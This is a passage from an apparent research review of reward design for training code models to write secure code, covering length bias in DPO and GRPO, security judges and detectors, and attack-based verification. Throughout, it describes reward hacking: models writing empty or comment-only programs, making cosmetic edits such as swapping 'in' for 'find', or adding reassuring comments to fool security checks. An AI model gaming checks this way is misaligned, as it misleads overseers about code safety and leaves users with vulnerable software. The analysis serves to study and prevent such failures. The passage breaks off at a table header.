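New pairs with a shorter secure side would avoid this trade-off. A good pair would label the two-line function that uses Flask's `send_from_directory` as preferred over the four-line function with no check. No published training experiment seems to be built around such pairs. Making them would require functional tests, because the program that always lists the folder `example` is also short and passes a security analyser.

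The opposite approach is to make the insecure program longer. Bian and colleagues padded a vulnerable function with comments to test a detector, but apparently nobody has trained a code model on pairs padded this way. A trainer could add comments to the four-line download function until it has as many tokens as the seven-line one. But if only rejected programs get this padding, the model may simply learn to avoid comments. SafeCoder's masks would mark the added comments as changed tokens, and the unlikelihood loss would lower their probability. The padding would have to appear equally often in preferred and rejected programs and have a mask of 0.

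Useful code that is irrelevant to the vulnerability would pad an insecure answer better than comments would. Gemini's image function is a natural example of a long insecure answer, because it checked that the visitor had supplied a name but not where that name pointed. Pairing it with a short secure function would teach the model that a check has to stop the attack.

The last option is to put length into the loss itself. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha$ points of reward for every token, which leads to a DPO loss with one extra term:

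$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)] + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\bigr)$$

The term $\alpha|y_w|$ penalizes length even though it has a plus sign. When the preferred answer is longer, the term makes the expression in the brackets larger, so the loss is already lower and the pair has less influence on the model, while pairs with a shorter preferred answer have more. In Park and colleagues' tests, this kept answers close to their original length. The win rate of models trained this way (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's) was close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries than that of DPO models whose answers were equally long.

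*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another correction, which made answers 10% to 40% shorter while improving their quality. Neither method seems to have been tried on security pairs.

The chat results may not carry over to code. The insecure download function has 40 tokens and the secure one has 70. In a chat answer, 30 extra tokens may well be padding, but here they are the path check. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the value Park and colleagues used for conversations, this pair starts training with 85% of its normal influence. At 0.05, which they used for summaries, that falls to 36%. With a strong length term, the model would therefore learn less from this pair than from one in which the repair only changes a number.

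## How can a reward pay for security without paying for bulk?

A reward can encourage security without favouring longer code by scoring what a program does and giving credit for security only if the program also works. The seven-line download function and the two-line one that calls Flask's `send_from_directory` then score the same, and both beat the four-line function. The main obstacle is that writing functional tests for thousands of training requests takes a lot of work. Wu, Du and colleagues used a length limit instead of tests, but it penalises some good repairs. Even when the reward ignores length, training can favour short or long programs because of how the training method averages over tokens.

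### How GRPO uses a reward

Many of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request $x$, the model writes a group of $G$ programs, and a scoring procedure gives each program $y_i$ a reward $R_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The result $A_i$, the advantage, is positive for programs that beat the group's average. Apart from some limits on how far the model can move in one step, training then increases

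$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{A_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in program $i$. Tokens in above-average programs become more probable and tokens in below-average programs less so. Only differences within the group matter. If every program gets the same security score, that score has no effect on training.

### A length bias outside the reward

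Dividing by $|y_i|$ gives each token in a short program more weight than each token in a long one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that, as a result, GRPO reinforces good answers more when they are short and penalizes bad answers less when they are long.

Suppose half the download functions in a group are secure, with an advantage of +1, and half are insecure, with −1. Dividing the advantage by the number of tokens gives the seven-line secure function, which has 70 tokens, a weight of 1/70. If the Flask version has 20 tokens, its weight is 1/20, so training reinforces it three and a half times as strongly. The four-line insecure function has 40 tokens and a weight of −1/40. Padding it to 80 tokens changes the weight to −1/80, which halves the penalty.

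The preference for short secure programs is harmless if the security signal is right, but the leniency towards long insecure programs is a problem because a model that rarely finds the secure solution may learn to write longer insecure code.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained a small model on mathematics problems. With GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer even after the reward's growth had slowed. The paper's modified version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and does not divide by the standard deviation. It prevented the runaway growth in length and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports that wrong answers were longer than right ones after a small model was trained with GRPO's averaging.

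It is less clear how much this matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has little effect in GRPO because the pushes from good and bad answers roughly balance, but it is stronger in the related method GSPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO has the drawback of making updates noisier. No one appears to have measured the effect on secure code.

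Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, does not have this bias as defined. It usually trains a second network to predict the reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction instead of a group average. But the Dr. GRPO paper found that all five open-source PPO programs it inspected divided by answer length anyway. Two security experiments discussed below are based on one of these programs, verl, so they may have the same bias.

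Skipping the division by the standard deviation also keeps a small length penalty from having a large effect. In the earlier example, dividing turned the insecure functions' reward lead of 0.03 into advantages of +1 and −1. Without the division, the advantages are +0.015 and −0.015.

### What happens when only one goal counts

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for functional correctness, for security, and for both. Their functional score is the share of tests passed. Their security score is 1 if an analyser they wrote finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise. The combined reward averages the two scores, and a program that doesn't run gets −1.

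The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 164 security-sensitive Python tasks (SecCodePLT+) and 85 database tasks (SafeSQL).

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Function only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Security only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
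| Combined | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

In SafeSQL, training on functional tests alone cut the share of secure programs from 88% to 6%, although a parameterised query is about as short as one that pastes in the user's text. Functional rewards can push a model towards insecure code even when security needs little or no extra length. The same analyser supplied the reward and the security figures, so the combined reward's results probably look somewhat better than they should.

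A model rewarded only for security can get the reward without writing working code. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues on another dataset, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. The models in the table mostly avoided this, but the smallest one, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 7% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks after security-only training, down from 13%.

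### Adding, multiplying and gating

An average of the two scores closes part of this loophole. Le and colleagues use GRPO with the formula

$$R = 0.5 f + 0.5 s$$

where $f$ is the share of functional tests passed and $s$ is 0 if an attack on the running program triggers a detected violation, and 1 otherwise. An empty function offers nothing to attack, so it gets $f = 0$, $s = 1$ and a reward of 0.5. A download function that works perfectly but has no path check gets $f = 1$, $s = 0$ and the same reward.

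Multiplying the scores removes the payment for useless code, but the product $f \cdot s$ is 0 for both programs, so they still tie. To separate them, a trainer can pay for function and add a security bonus in proportion to how well the program works:

$$R = \frac{f(1 + s)}{2}$$

| Download function | $f$ | $s$ | Average | Product | Function plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
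| Refuses every request | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Works, no path check | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Works, with path check | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A function that refuses every request passes only one of four functional tests, but the average still gives it a higher score than a working insecure function. Only the last formula ranks the working insecure function above both useless ones.

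It is debatable whether an insecure function should score higher than one that does nothing. A user will notice that a function does nothing and won't deploy it, but may well deploy the insecure one. For training, though, the insecure function is a better starting point because it needs only three more lines to be secure.

The tie also matters less when a group contains at least one program that is both secure and correct, because that program gets the highest reward under all three formulas and training moves the model towards it. With the plain average, Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to a secure-and-correct rate of 68.7% on held-out tasks, measured with tests that the reward didn't use. The formula matters most for hard requests, where no program in the group achieves both goals. If all eight programs are either useless or insecure and all score 0.5, the model learns nothing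 from that request. If each insecure program also fails one test, the average favours the useless ones.

A stricter option is a gate, which gives no security credit until the program passes every functional test. The function that refuses every request would then get no security credit. But a weak model may rarely write a program that passes every test, and until it does, the reward gives it no information about security. A tiered reward, such as SecureVibe's, is another way to rank outcomes.

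Gates can also make the security signal more reliable. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward, not specific to security, that includes a score from the Python analyser Pylint. The score counts only if the program parses, because Pylint is unreliable on malformed code.

### A security score that never changed

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, show what can happen without such a gate. Their reward is

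$$R = 0.6 f + 0.4 s$$

where $s$ comes from the analyser Bandit. The unequal weights break the tie, since a perfect but insecure program gets at least 0.6 and a useless secure one gets 0.4.

One reward for training a model on competitive-programming problems gives partial credit, because the model almost never solved them and a reward for passing tests would nearly always be zero. The reward $f$ is 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This helps the model distinguish a program that only lacks a `print` statement from nonsense.

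In a pilot with 20 problems per model, Bandit flagged nothing in any program, so the security score was always 1. One trained model wrote valid Python for only three of the 20 problems, yet all 20 of its answers counted as secure. With these weights, a program that can't run gets 0.4. A program that runs and prints an answer but fails every test would get only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if it had the lowest possible security score.

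The best model wrote valid Python for 12 of the 20 problems and passed at least one test on one of them. Its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.40 for the others. The security score alone contributes 0.40, so the reported averages seem to leave out the partial credit. The model before reinforcement learning wrote valid Python for nine of the 20 problems, which alone should have raised its average to at least 0.45.

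A model can't learn anything about security from a security score that is the same for every program. The choice of problems probably explains much of this uniformity, because a program that reads numbers and prints an answer gives an attacker little to exploit. Training needs requests for which the model sometimes writes insecure code and sometimes doesn't.

### SecCoderX: a reward without functional tests

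For their method, SecCoderX, Wu and colleagues wrote 24,000 such requests, each likely to produce code with a particular weakness. Writing functional tests for all of them would have been too expensive. They considered having a language model judge functionality, but thought commercial models too costly and open ones too unreliable. So they measured how far each new program departed from the one the model had written before training.

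The security score comes from a judge model. The judge is a version of Qwen3-8B, a general model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on 37,000 examples of vulnerable and safe code. For each example, GPT-4.1 wrote an analysis in three steps: what the code does, which weaknesses it might have, and whether each one is present. The judge was then trained with GRPO on further examples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

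The finished judge had an average F1 score of 67.9 on four collections of labelled code, compared with 57.7 for the original Qwen3-8B and 66.3 for GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on the labels without the written analyses lowered the score to 53.8. The finished judge caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, but about 41% of the programs it flagged were not labelled vulnerable. Wu and colleagues still preferred it to conventional analysers, which they found slower and less accurate. Some of those analysers also work only on complete programs that compile.

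The full reward has five parts:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}} \cdot r_{\text{len}} \cdot (1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

- $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge finds the code secure, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{len}}$ compares the number of lines with the original answer. It is 1 for anything from 30% shorter to 50% longer, −0.5 for code between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 for anything beyond those limits.
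- $r_{\text{ast}}$ is a similarity score from 0 to 1. Software turns both programs into syntax trees, which show how statements and expressions nest, and removes the variable names. The score is the share of the original tree's branches that also appear in the new one.
- The last term multiplies the scores, so that secure code earns a large bonus if it has a similar length and structure to the original.

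The length limits let code grow more than it can shrink because Wu and colleagues expect most security fixes to add code, such as an `if` statement. The lower limit is meant to stop the model from writing empty programs.

The table gives the reward for several programs, assuming a format score of 1 and a similarity of 0.7.

| Program | $r_{\text{vul}}$ | $r_{\text{len}}$ | Last term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
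| Secure, 30% longer | 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Insecure, same length | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | −1.7 | 0.8 |
| Insecure, 55% longer | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Secure, 55% longer | 2 | −2 | −6.8 | −5.8 |

Within the limits, a secure program 5% longer than the original gets the same length score as one 45% longer, so the model gains nothing by adding lines.

Above the upper limit, the last term lowers the reward for secure code. At 55% longer, the secure program scores 4.8 points less than the insecure one, because the multiplication makes the length penalty larger when the code is secure. Greater similarity lowers the score further, and a secure program that keeps the whole original structure would get −7. An empty program has a similarity of 0 and gets −3 if the judge calls it secure, so it scores higher than a working, secure program that is slightly too long.

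GRPO trains the model on this ordering. In a group of the secure program that is 30% longer, the insecure program of unchanged length and the two programs that are 55% longer, the average reward is 0.65. The insecure program of unchanged length has an advantage of +0.28, so training makes it more probable. The secure program that is 55% longer has the lowest advantage, −1.35.

One fix would be to drop the last term whenever the length score is negative. The secure program that is 55% longer would then get 1 instead of −5.8, which is better than the insecure program of the same length but still worse than the unchanged insecure one. It would rank ahead of both only if the length penalty were also smaller than 1 point.

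### What the length term did

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the full reward, then repeated the training with one part of the reward removed at a time. The scores are averages over two security benchmarks.

| Reward | Secure | Functionality | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| Full reward | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |
| Without the security score | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
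| Without the length score | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Without the similarity score | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Without the format score | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

(The last four rows give the change from the full reward, in points.)

Removing the length score reduced security almost as much as removing the security score, and erased nearly all the gain from training. This is surprising because the length score was meant to protect functionality, which rose slightly without it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the length limits help the model find small, local repairs by keeping it from writing completely different programs.

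That may be right, but length also appears in the last term of the reward, so removing it can change both how much the model gains from being secure and how long its programs can be. The table doesn't include program lengths, so we can't tell from it whether programs grew without the limits. The similarity score protected functionality, though the model's ESR was slightly higher without it. Differences of half a point could easily be chance.

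### When a percentage limit makes sense

If the model's original answer had been the insecure four-line download function, SecCoderX would have penalised the seven-line repair, which is 75% longer. It would also have penalised the two-line Flask version, which is exactly 50% shorter and falls just outside the lower limit. The insecure original would have scored higher than either.

Wu and colleagues avoid this case by discarding every request whose original answer has fewer than five lines. But adding three lines to a five-line function still exceeds the limit, since it lengthens the function by 60%. A repair that adds $k$ lines fits only if the original has at least $2k$ lines, so a three-line repair needs an original of at least six.

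This is a serious restriction for some short functions. Watsonx's seven-line `ping` function, for example, grew to 36 lines once it validated its input. Some of those lines may have been unnecessary, but the restriction would have limited a safe version to ten.

For longer programs, the limit is generous. Few of the repairs in PrimeVul lengthened the function by more than 15%, and secure web backends in BaxBench were only slightly longer than insecure ones. A model that expands a 100-line program to 160 lines has probably done more than repair it. A percentage limit is therefore reasonable when the original is fairly long, already does what the user asked, and has no tests to check whether the new version still does.

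The length limit is less suitable when the original program left out most of what security requires, since the worst programs then have the least room for repair. The limit also depends on a single answer from the untrained model, so if that answer happened to be wordy, the new program can be wordy too.

A simple improvement would be to allow 50% more lines or ten more lines, whichever is greater. The three-line path check would then pass, though the watsonx repair still wouldn't. For requests based on real fix pairs, the trainer could instead measure length against the repaired version, which already contains the defence.

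None of these limits penalizes unnecessary code below the ceiling, so a 40-line program can gain 20 lines of pointless checks without losing reward. The similarity score doesn't prevent this, because it measures how much of the original code remains and leaves out most of what the model adds.

### Paying for individual tokens

All the rewards so far give one number to a whole program. If a 70-token function is secure, GRPO makes all 70 tokens more probable, although only about 30 belong to the path check. Quan, Li and colleagues argue in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) that this obscures the tokens that matter. In their method, SRCode, a much larger model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a defence. Each marked token receives a reward of 0.2.

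The same large model also looks for vulnerabilities. If it finds any, it sets a penalty according to their number and severity, and the method spreads this penalty evenly over all the tokens. Quan and colleagues chose this because a vulnerability often consists of something missing, such as a check, and then no particular token is to blame. Each token's reward is

$$r_t = r_{\text{orig},t} + 0.2 \cdot m_t - \frac{p}{L}$$

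where $r_{\text{orig},t}$ comes from a separate reward model, $m_t$ is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest, $p$ is the penalty and $L$ is the program's length in tokens.

This formula pays for bulk. Over the whole program, the penalty adds up to $p$ regardless of length, but the bonus grows with every marked token. A 30-token path check earns 6 points. If the model adds the redundant test for `..` and the larger model marks its tokens as a defence, a further 12 tokens earn another 2.4 points. (PPO's estimates of future reward change these totals, but they don't put a ceiling on the bonus.)

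There is little sign so far that this happened. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with PPO and tested it on CWEval's C and C++ tasks. Fine-tuning alone gave a secure-and-correct rate of 32.7%, adding PPO with ordinary rewards lowered it to 30.8%, and adding token rewards raised it to 38.5%. These percentages fit a set of 52 tasks, which would mean the model solved four more tasks with token rewards than with ordinary rewards alone. The model also did slightly better than the original on one test of general programming and equally well on another.

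In the published example, the model had to read a list index from a string and return −1 if the index was invalid. Without token rewards, it printed an error message and shut down the program, which the task had forbidden. With token rewards, it wrote nearly the same check but returned −1. The better program was also shorter, but one chosen example doesn't show how length changed overall.

Splitting a fixed bonus among the marked tokens would remove the incentive to add more of them. A 6-point bonus would give a 30-token check 0.2 points per token and a 42-token check about 0.14, for the same total. The trainer could also reward only checks whose removal lets an attack succeed. That would exclude the test for `..` but would require running every program several times.

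### Penalising length among programs that pass

With good tests, a reward such as $f(1 + s)/2$ gives the same score to a secure seven-line function and to a nine-line one with a pointless extra check, unless a functional test includes a file called `report..final.pdf`, which the check would reject. Otherwise, the reward neither encourages nor discourages the check. A trainer who wants shorter code could subtract a small amount for length, but only from programs that pass every functional and security test, so that the four-line download function would gain nothing from being short.

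Security tests cover only some attacks. Suppose a download function limits how many files a visitor can request per minute, and no test checks this. Removing the limit makes the program shorter without failing any test, so the length penalty favours removing it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify even a tiny penalty. Dr. GRPO avoids that, but the penalty still rewards the model for deleting any defence that the tests don't cover.

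## How does the security signal go wrong during training?

A security signal can wrongly flag secure code or pass insecure code. Both mistakes matter more in training than in a one-off review, because the model learns to write more of whatever scores well. The scores can then rise steadily while the code stays as insecure as before. In one experiment, a language model judge's ratings showed a 16-point rise in secure programs, but independent tests found no gain. Signals based on running attacks have been much more reliable, but they miss any vulnerability that those attacks don't test.

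### Static analysers

A static analyser checks a program for known signs of problems without running it. Peng and colleagues examined a CodeQL rule for incomplete checks on web addresses, such as a check meant to stop a website from redirecting visitors to an untrusted site. The rule flags unreliable ways of checking an address, including Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure checks, missed two other insecure ones that differed only slightly, and wrongly flagged a secure one.

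An invented pair shows how this can happen. Both lines accept `https://attacker.test/?example.com`, which leads to the attacker's site:

```python
if "example.com" in url: return redirect(url)
if url.find("example.com") != -1: return redirect(url)
```

A rule that matches `in` flags only the upper line, so switching to `find` removes the warning but leaves the flaw. A secure check might extract the hostname from the URL and use `endswith` to test whether it ends in `.example.com`, but a rule that matched only the method name would flag that check too.

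More thorough analysers follow data through the program. Yao and colleagues built one for their training method, REAL. It checks whether any user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing through a safeguard. Unlike a search for bad commands, this can reveal a missing check. They designed the analyser to miss as few flaws as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, and wanted it to steer the model towards code that is easy to analyse. But it identifies safeguards by rules of thumb, so it may miss a sound check written in an unusual way.

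Ordinary analysers are poor at detecting missing checks. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) ran four analysers on programs that 12 models had written for 899 tasks with functional and security tests. The analysers reported a relevant weakness in only 15% of the programs that worked but failed a security test, and in 12% of the secure programs, so a warning barely helped to distinguish insecure programs from secure ones.

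Analysers also work poorly on incomplete code. CyberSecEval, an older benchmark, lists 1,916 code samples as vulnerable, but when Peng and colleagues ran the benchmark's own analyser on them, it flagged only 562. They blame syntax errors and missing libraries in the samples. A gate like those described earlier would stop such code from getting security credit.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns to recognise vulnerable code from labelled examples, so nobody has to write a rule for each pattern. *SecCodePRM*, by Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, is one that scores a program step by step, where a step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. For step $t$, the score is

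$$r_t = P_t(\text{secure}) - P_t(\text{vulnerable})$$

which lies between −1 and 1. The score for the whole program is a weighted average that gives the riskiest steps the most weight.

For fix pairs, the training labels come from comparing the vulnerable and repaired versions. A step in the vulnerable version counts as vulnerable if the repair changed it, and every step in the repaired version counts as secure. On its own, this rule would label no step in the four-line download function as vulnerable, because the repair only adds lines.

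As a detector, SecCodePRM classified both versions correctly in 93.7% of PrimeVul's test pairs, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4, the best general model tested. The gap is so large that SecCodePRM may have learned something peculiar to PrimeVul, especially as its accuracy on another collection, SVEN, was only 72%. It was also useful for choosing among finished programs. When it picked one of 20 answers that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had written for each CWEval task, 42.9% of its picks were secure and correct, compared with 32.7% for picking the most probable answer.

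Yu and colleagues noticed that a detector could get good results by measuring code length. In BigVul, vulnerable functions averaged 720 tokens and secure ones 256. In the part of PrimeVul without fix pairs, the averages were 1,508 and 342. They left both out of the training data so that the detector wouldn't learn this shortcut.

### How a detector learns that longer means vulnerable

Bian and colleagues trained four vulnerability detectors on PrimeVul, a dataset in which longer functions are more often vulnerable, but repairs usually make a function longer. On test pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, each detector gave the vulnerable version the higher risk score less than half the time.

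The detectors did worse when the repair added more length to the function. One of them, CodeBERT, ranked 48.9% of pairs correctly when the repair lengthened the function by up to 2%, but only 25.8% when it added more than 15%. The latter figure is based on 91 pairs and has a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 35%, so the low score is unlikely to be due to chance.

To separate the effect of length from that of the code, let $s(c, L)$ be the detector's estimate that code with content $c$ and length $L$ is vulnerable. A plus sign marks the vulnerable version and a minus sign the fixed one. The difference between their scores is then

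$$s(c^+, L^+) - s(c^-, L^-) = \underbrace{s(c^+, L^-) - s(c^-, L^-)}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{s(c^+, L^+) - s(c^+, L^-)}_{\text{length}}$$

The content term compares the two versions at the same length, and the length term compares the vulnerable code with itself at two lengths. Suppose a vulnerable function scores 0.40, the same code padded to the length of the repaired version scores 0.55, and the repaired version scores 0.48. The content term is 0.55 − 0.48 = +0.07, so the detector responds to the repair. But the length term is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15. The two terms add to −0.08, so the detector rates the repaired function as riskier than the original.

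Bian and colleagues tested this on 133 pairs in which the repair had made the function longer. They took real comments from unrelated functions, excluding any that mentioned checks, errors or safety, and inserted them into the vulnerable version at the point of the repair. Without the added comments, the four detectors ranked between 12% and 28% of these pairs correctly. When the comments made the vulnerable version longer than the repaired one, the detectors ranked 59% to 91% correctly, although the comments did not change how the code ran. When both versions received the same comments, the detectors ranked only 20% to 33% correctly, so the improvement came mainly from the change in relative length.

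At equal length, CodeBERT ranked 83% of the pairs correctly and the detector CodeT5 ranked 77% correctly, so both had learned something about the repairs. The other two ranked close to 50% correctly. When the padding was comments made only of hyphens, CodeBERT ranked 28% correctly at equal length, so token count isn't the whole explanation.

If a detector like this supplied the reward, training would make a code model less likely to write longer secure programs. For repairs that lengthen the code by more than 15%, CodeBERT would give the vulnerable version the better score in about three pairs out of four. The path check lengthens the download function by 75%, so training might well make the model more likely to write the four-line version without it.

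This is an inference, since Bian and colleagues didn't train a code model with their detectors, which were small classifiers for C and C++ functions, unlike the reward models in published training experiments. SecCodePRM's training data was chosen to avoid the shortcut, and SecCoderX's judge writes an analysis before its verdict. Nobody appears to have run the padding test on either.

A detector can also be biased towards longer code. When Bian and colleagues trained CodeBERT on BigVul, it correctly ranked 82% of the pairs with long repairs, and its risk scores tended to fall as repairs grew longer. A reward based on that detector might favour extra code. BigVul's training set contained the repaired versions of 98% of its vulnerable functions, all labelled secure, which gave the detector many examples of longer functions that were safe. Removing those versions and making vulnerability rise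 more steeply with length cut the share of correctly ranked pairs from 82% to 44%. Anyone training a detector for use as a reward should therefore keep the repaired versions in the data and run the padding test afterwards.

### How far CFVul corrects the shortcut

Bian and colleagues' remedy, CFVul, changes the detector in three ways:

- It reads the whole function in overlapping pieces. CodeBERT normally reads only the first 510 tokens, so it can't see a repair further down.
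- It receives the function's length as a separate input. During training, it gets the same length for both versions of a fix pair and learns to give the vulnerable one the higher score.
- When it scores new code, it replaces the real length with 32 fixed lengths in turn and averages the results.

CFVul raised CodeBERT's share of correctly ranked pairs from 41.9% to 59.4%. For repairs that add more than 15% to the code's length, the share rose from 25.8% to 48.4%, which is still no better than chance. On these repairs, CFVul helped CodeT5 more (19.2% to 60.4%) and the detector UniXcoder less (28.0% to 34.1%).

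The correction is incomplete because the detector's input still contains information about code length. Adding ordinary comments to a vulnerable function raised CFVul's risk score in about 74% of pairs, compared with 98% for CodeBERT. CFVul also found fewer of the vulnerable functions in the full test set (20.9% instead of 29.6%).

A reward that is right on 59% of pairs would be weak, though better than one that is usually wrong. The experiments also don't test changes that look like repairs but leave the flaw in place. These matter in training because a code model trained to satisfy a detector could produce many of them.

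### Language models that judge source code

A language model can judge unfamiliar code without a rule or a labelled dataset, but it must infer from the text how the program would behave under attack. Le and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on programs written for CWEval. It flagged 50.4% of the secure cases as insecure and missed 28.1% of the insecure ones.

Comparing several answers to one request should be easier, because the judge only has to find the best. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol sets of working programs that included both secure and insecure ones. It chose a secure program in 68% of sets, compared with 53% for a random choice. Choosing the program with the most lines that test a condition or raise an error did so in 54%, so the number of such lines was almost useless as a sign of security.

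Rahman and colleagues' method also uses a language model but doesn't ask it to judge the code. The model is given a finished program twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once with an instruction to review its style. For each token, the method measures how much less likely the model is to copy it during the security review than during the style review. A missing check shows up on the line where the model would have inserted it. The method removes comments first, because a comment such as "prevent path traversal" could lead the model to treat a broken check as a working one. On the same sets, the method chose secure code 77% of the time, although its margin of error overlaps with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

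This method could have acquired a length bias of its own. Measurements for individual tokens contain random error, and the method keeps only the positive ones. Adding them up would give even a perfectly secure program of $n$ tokens an expected risk score of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, n$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error. The 70-token download function would collect 75% more false risk than the 40-token one. Rahman and colleagues avoid most of this by using only the riskiest statement's score, which grows much more slowly with the number of statements.

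The same problem can affect any judge that checks a program piece by piece and rejects it if one piece looks dangerous. If each secure piece independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a secure program with 10 pieces has an 18% chance of rejection and one with 15 pieces has a 26% chance. The judge can therefore reject longer secure programs more often without having learned that long code is bad.

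### Judging an attack by what happens

FALCON, Le and colleagues' method, runs attacks on the program and judges the results. It uses a language model to invent the attacks but doesn't let that model decide whether they succeeded. For the download function, the process could go like this:

1. The attacking model writes a short script. It puts a file containing a unique marker outside `/srv/files`, calls `download` with a path that leads to the file, and prints the result. The instructions forbid it to state what the result should be.
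2. The script runs in an isolated environment. Software records a trace, which includes the input, the result, any errors and the functions that ran.
3. Fixed rules examine the trace. One rule covers crashes, and 21 others cover particular weaknesses. If the marker appears in the result, the rule for path traversal marks the function as insecure.
4. If the rules can't decide, a language model judges the trace. It sees the task description but never the program's code.

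This separation makes each job easier because the attacking model doesn't need the right answer, and the verifier only has to assess one event instead of everything the program might do. A reassuring comment or an extra check that never runs can't directly affect the verdict, because the verifier never reads the code.

The attacking model can still produce false evidence. It might define its own function called `download` and attack that, or open the secret file itself and report a leak. FALCON rejects scripts that replace the function under test and uses the trace to confirm that the real function produced the result. In tests with coding agents on SusVibes, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 scripts.

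Le and colleagues compared the verdicts with CWEval's known answers. The last column is the share of insecure cases flagged minus the share of secure cases flagged, so random guessing would score 0.

| Signal | Secure cases flagged | Insecure cases missed | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on code | 18.0% | 66.4% | 56.7% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.2 on code | 50.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 22 points |
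| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on code | 37.3% | 26.9% | 67.2% | 36 points |
| GPT-5.2 on traces | 23.9% | 0.2% | 88.0% | 76 points |
| FALCON, fixed rules only | 2.3% | 2.6% | 97.5% | 95 points |
| FALCON, rules and GPT-5.2 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 98.6% | 97 points |

GPT-5.2 did much better with traces, but it still flagged nearly a quarter of the secure cases as insecure. The fixed rules removed most of those false alarms. They also settled most cases without a model, so the full verifier cost about a fourteenth as much as asking GPT-5.2 to judge the code.

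The comparison favours FALCON in one respect, because its verifier received traces of CWEval's own attacks. The table therefore measures how well the verifier recognises a successful attack, not how often FALCON's attacking model would find one.

### What each kind of error teaches

If the reward is 1 for code judged "secure" and 0 for code judged "insecure", the last column of the table is also the average reward advantage of secure programs over insecure ones. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, secure programs would average about 0.50 and insecure ones 0.28. Training could still work if the errors were random, because they would average out over many programs and leave a weak push toward secure code.

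A judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of code, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to exploit the mistakes that raise its reward.

False alarms teach the model to write over-defensive code. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects the seven-line download function but accepts a version that adds the redundant test for `..`, catches every possible error and writes a warning to a log. Only the second version earns the security reward, so the model learns to make these additions. Over thousands of requests, such errors would make its programs longer and less useful. A judge with the length shortcut would instead make programs shorter, because its false alarms fall mostly on longer secure code.

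When the security check misses some flaws, a model can learn to make cosmetic changes instead of real repairs. If a rule catches a flaw written with `in` but not the same flaw written with `find`, the model can earn the full reward by switching from one to the other. If a judge reads the code instead, a comment, a reassuring function name or a check in the wrong place could also earn the reward. These changes are often easier to discover than a real repair because they don't have to keep the program working correctly under attack.

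Le and colleagues considered false alarms the greater danger in training, so they accepted more missed flaws. FALCON's reward gives a program a security score of 0 only when a fixed rule detects a violation. The program gets a 1 if the evidence is unclear or no test attack succeeded. They leave out the language model that judges unclear traces, because a mistaken penalty could push the model being trained towards defensive code that works less well.

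### When the signal improves and the code doesn't

Le and colleagues first tested the signals without any training. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, then revised it up to five times using feedback from one signal. CWEval's own tests, which were not part of any signal, measured the real result.

| Feedback | Rise in programs the signal called secure | Rise in secure-and-correct rate |
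|---|---|---|
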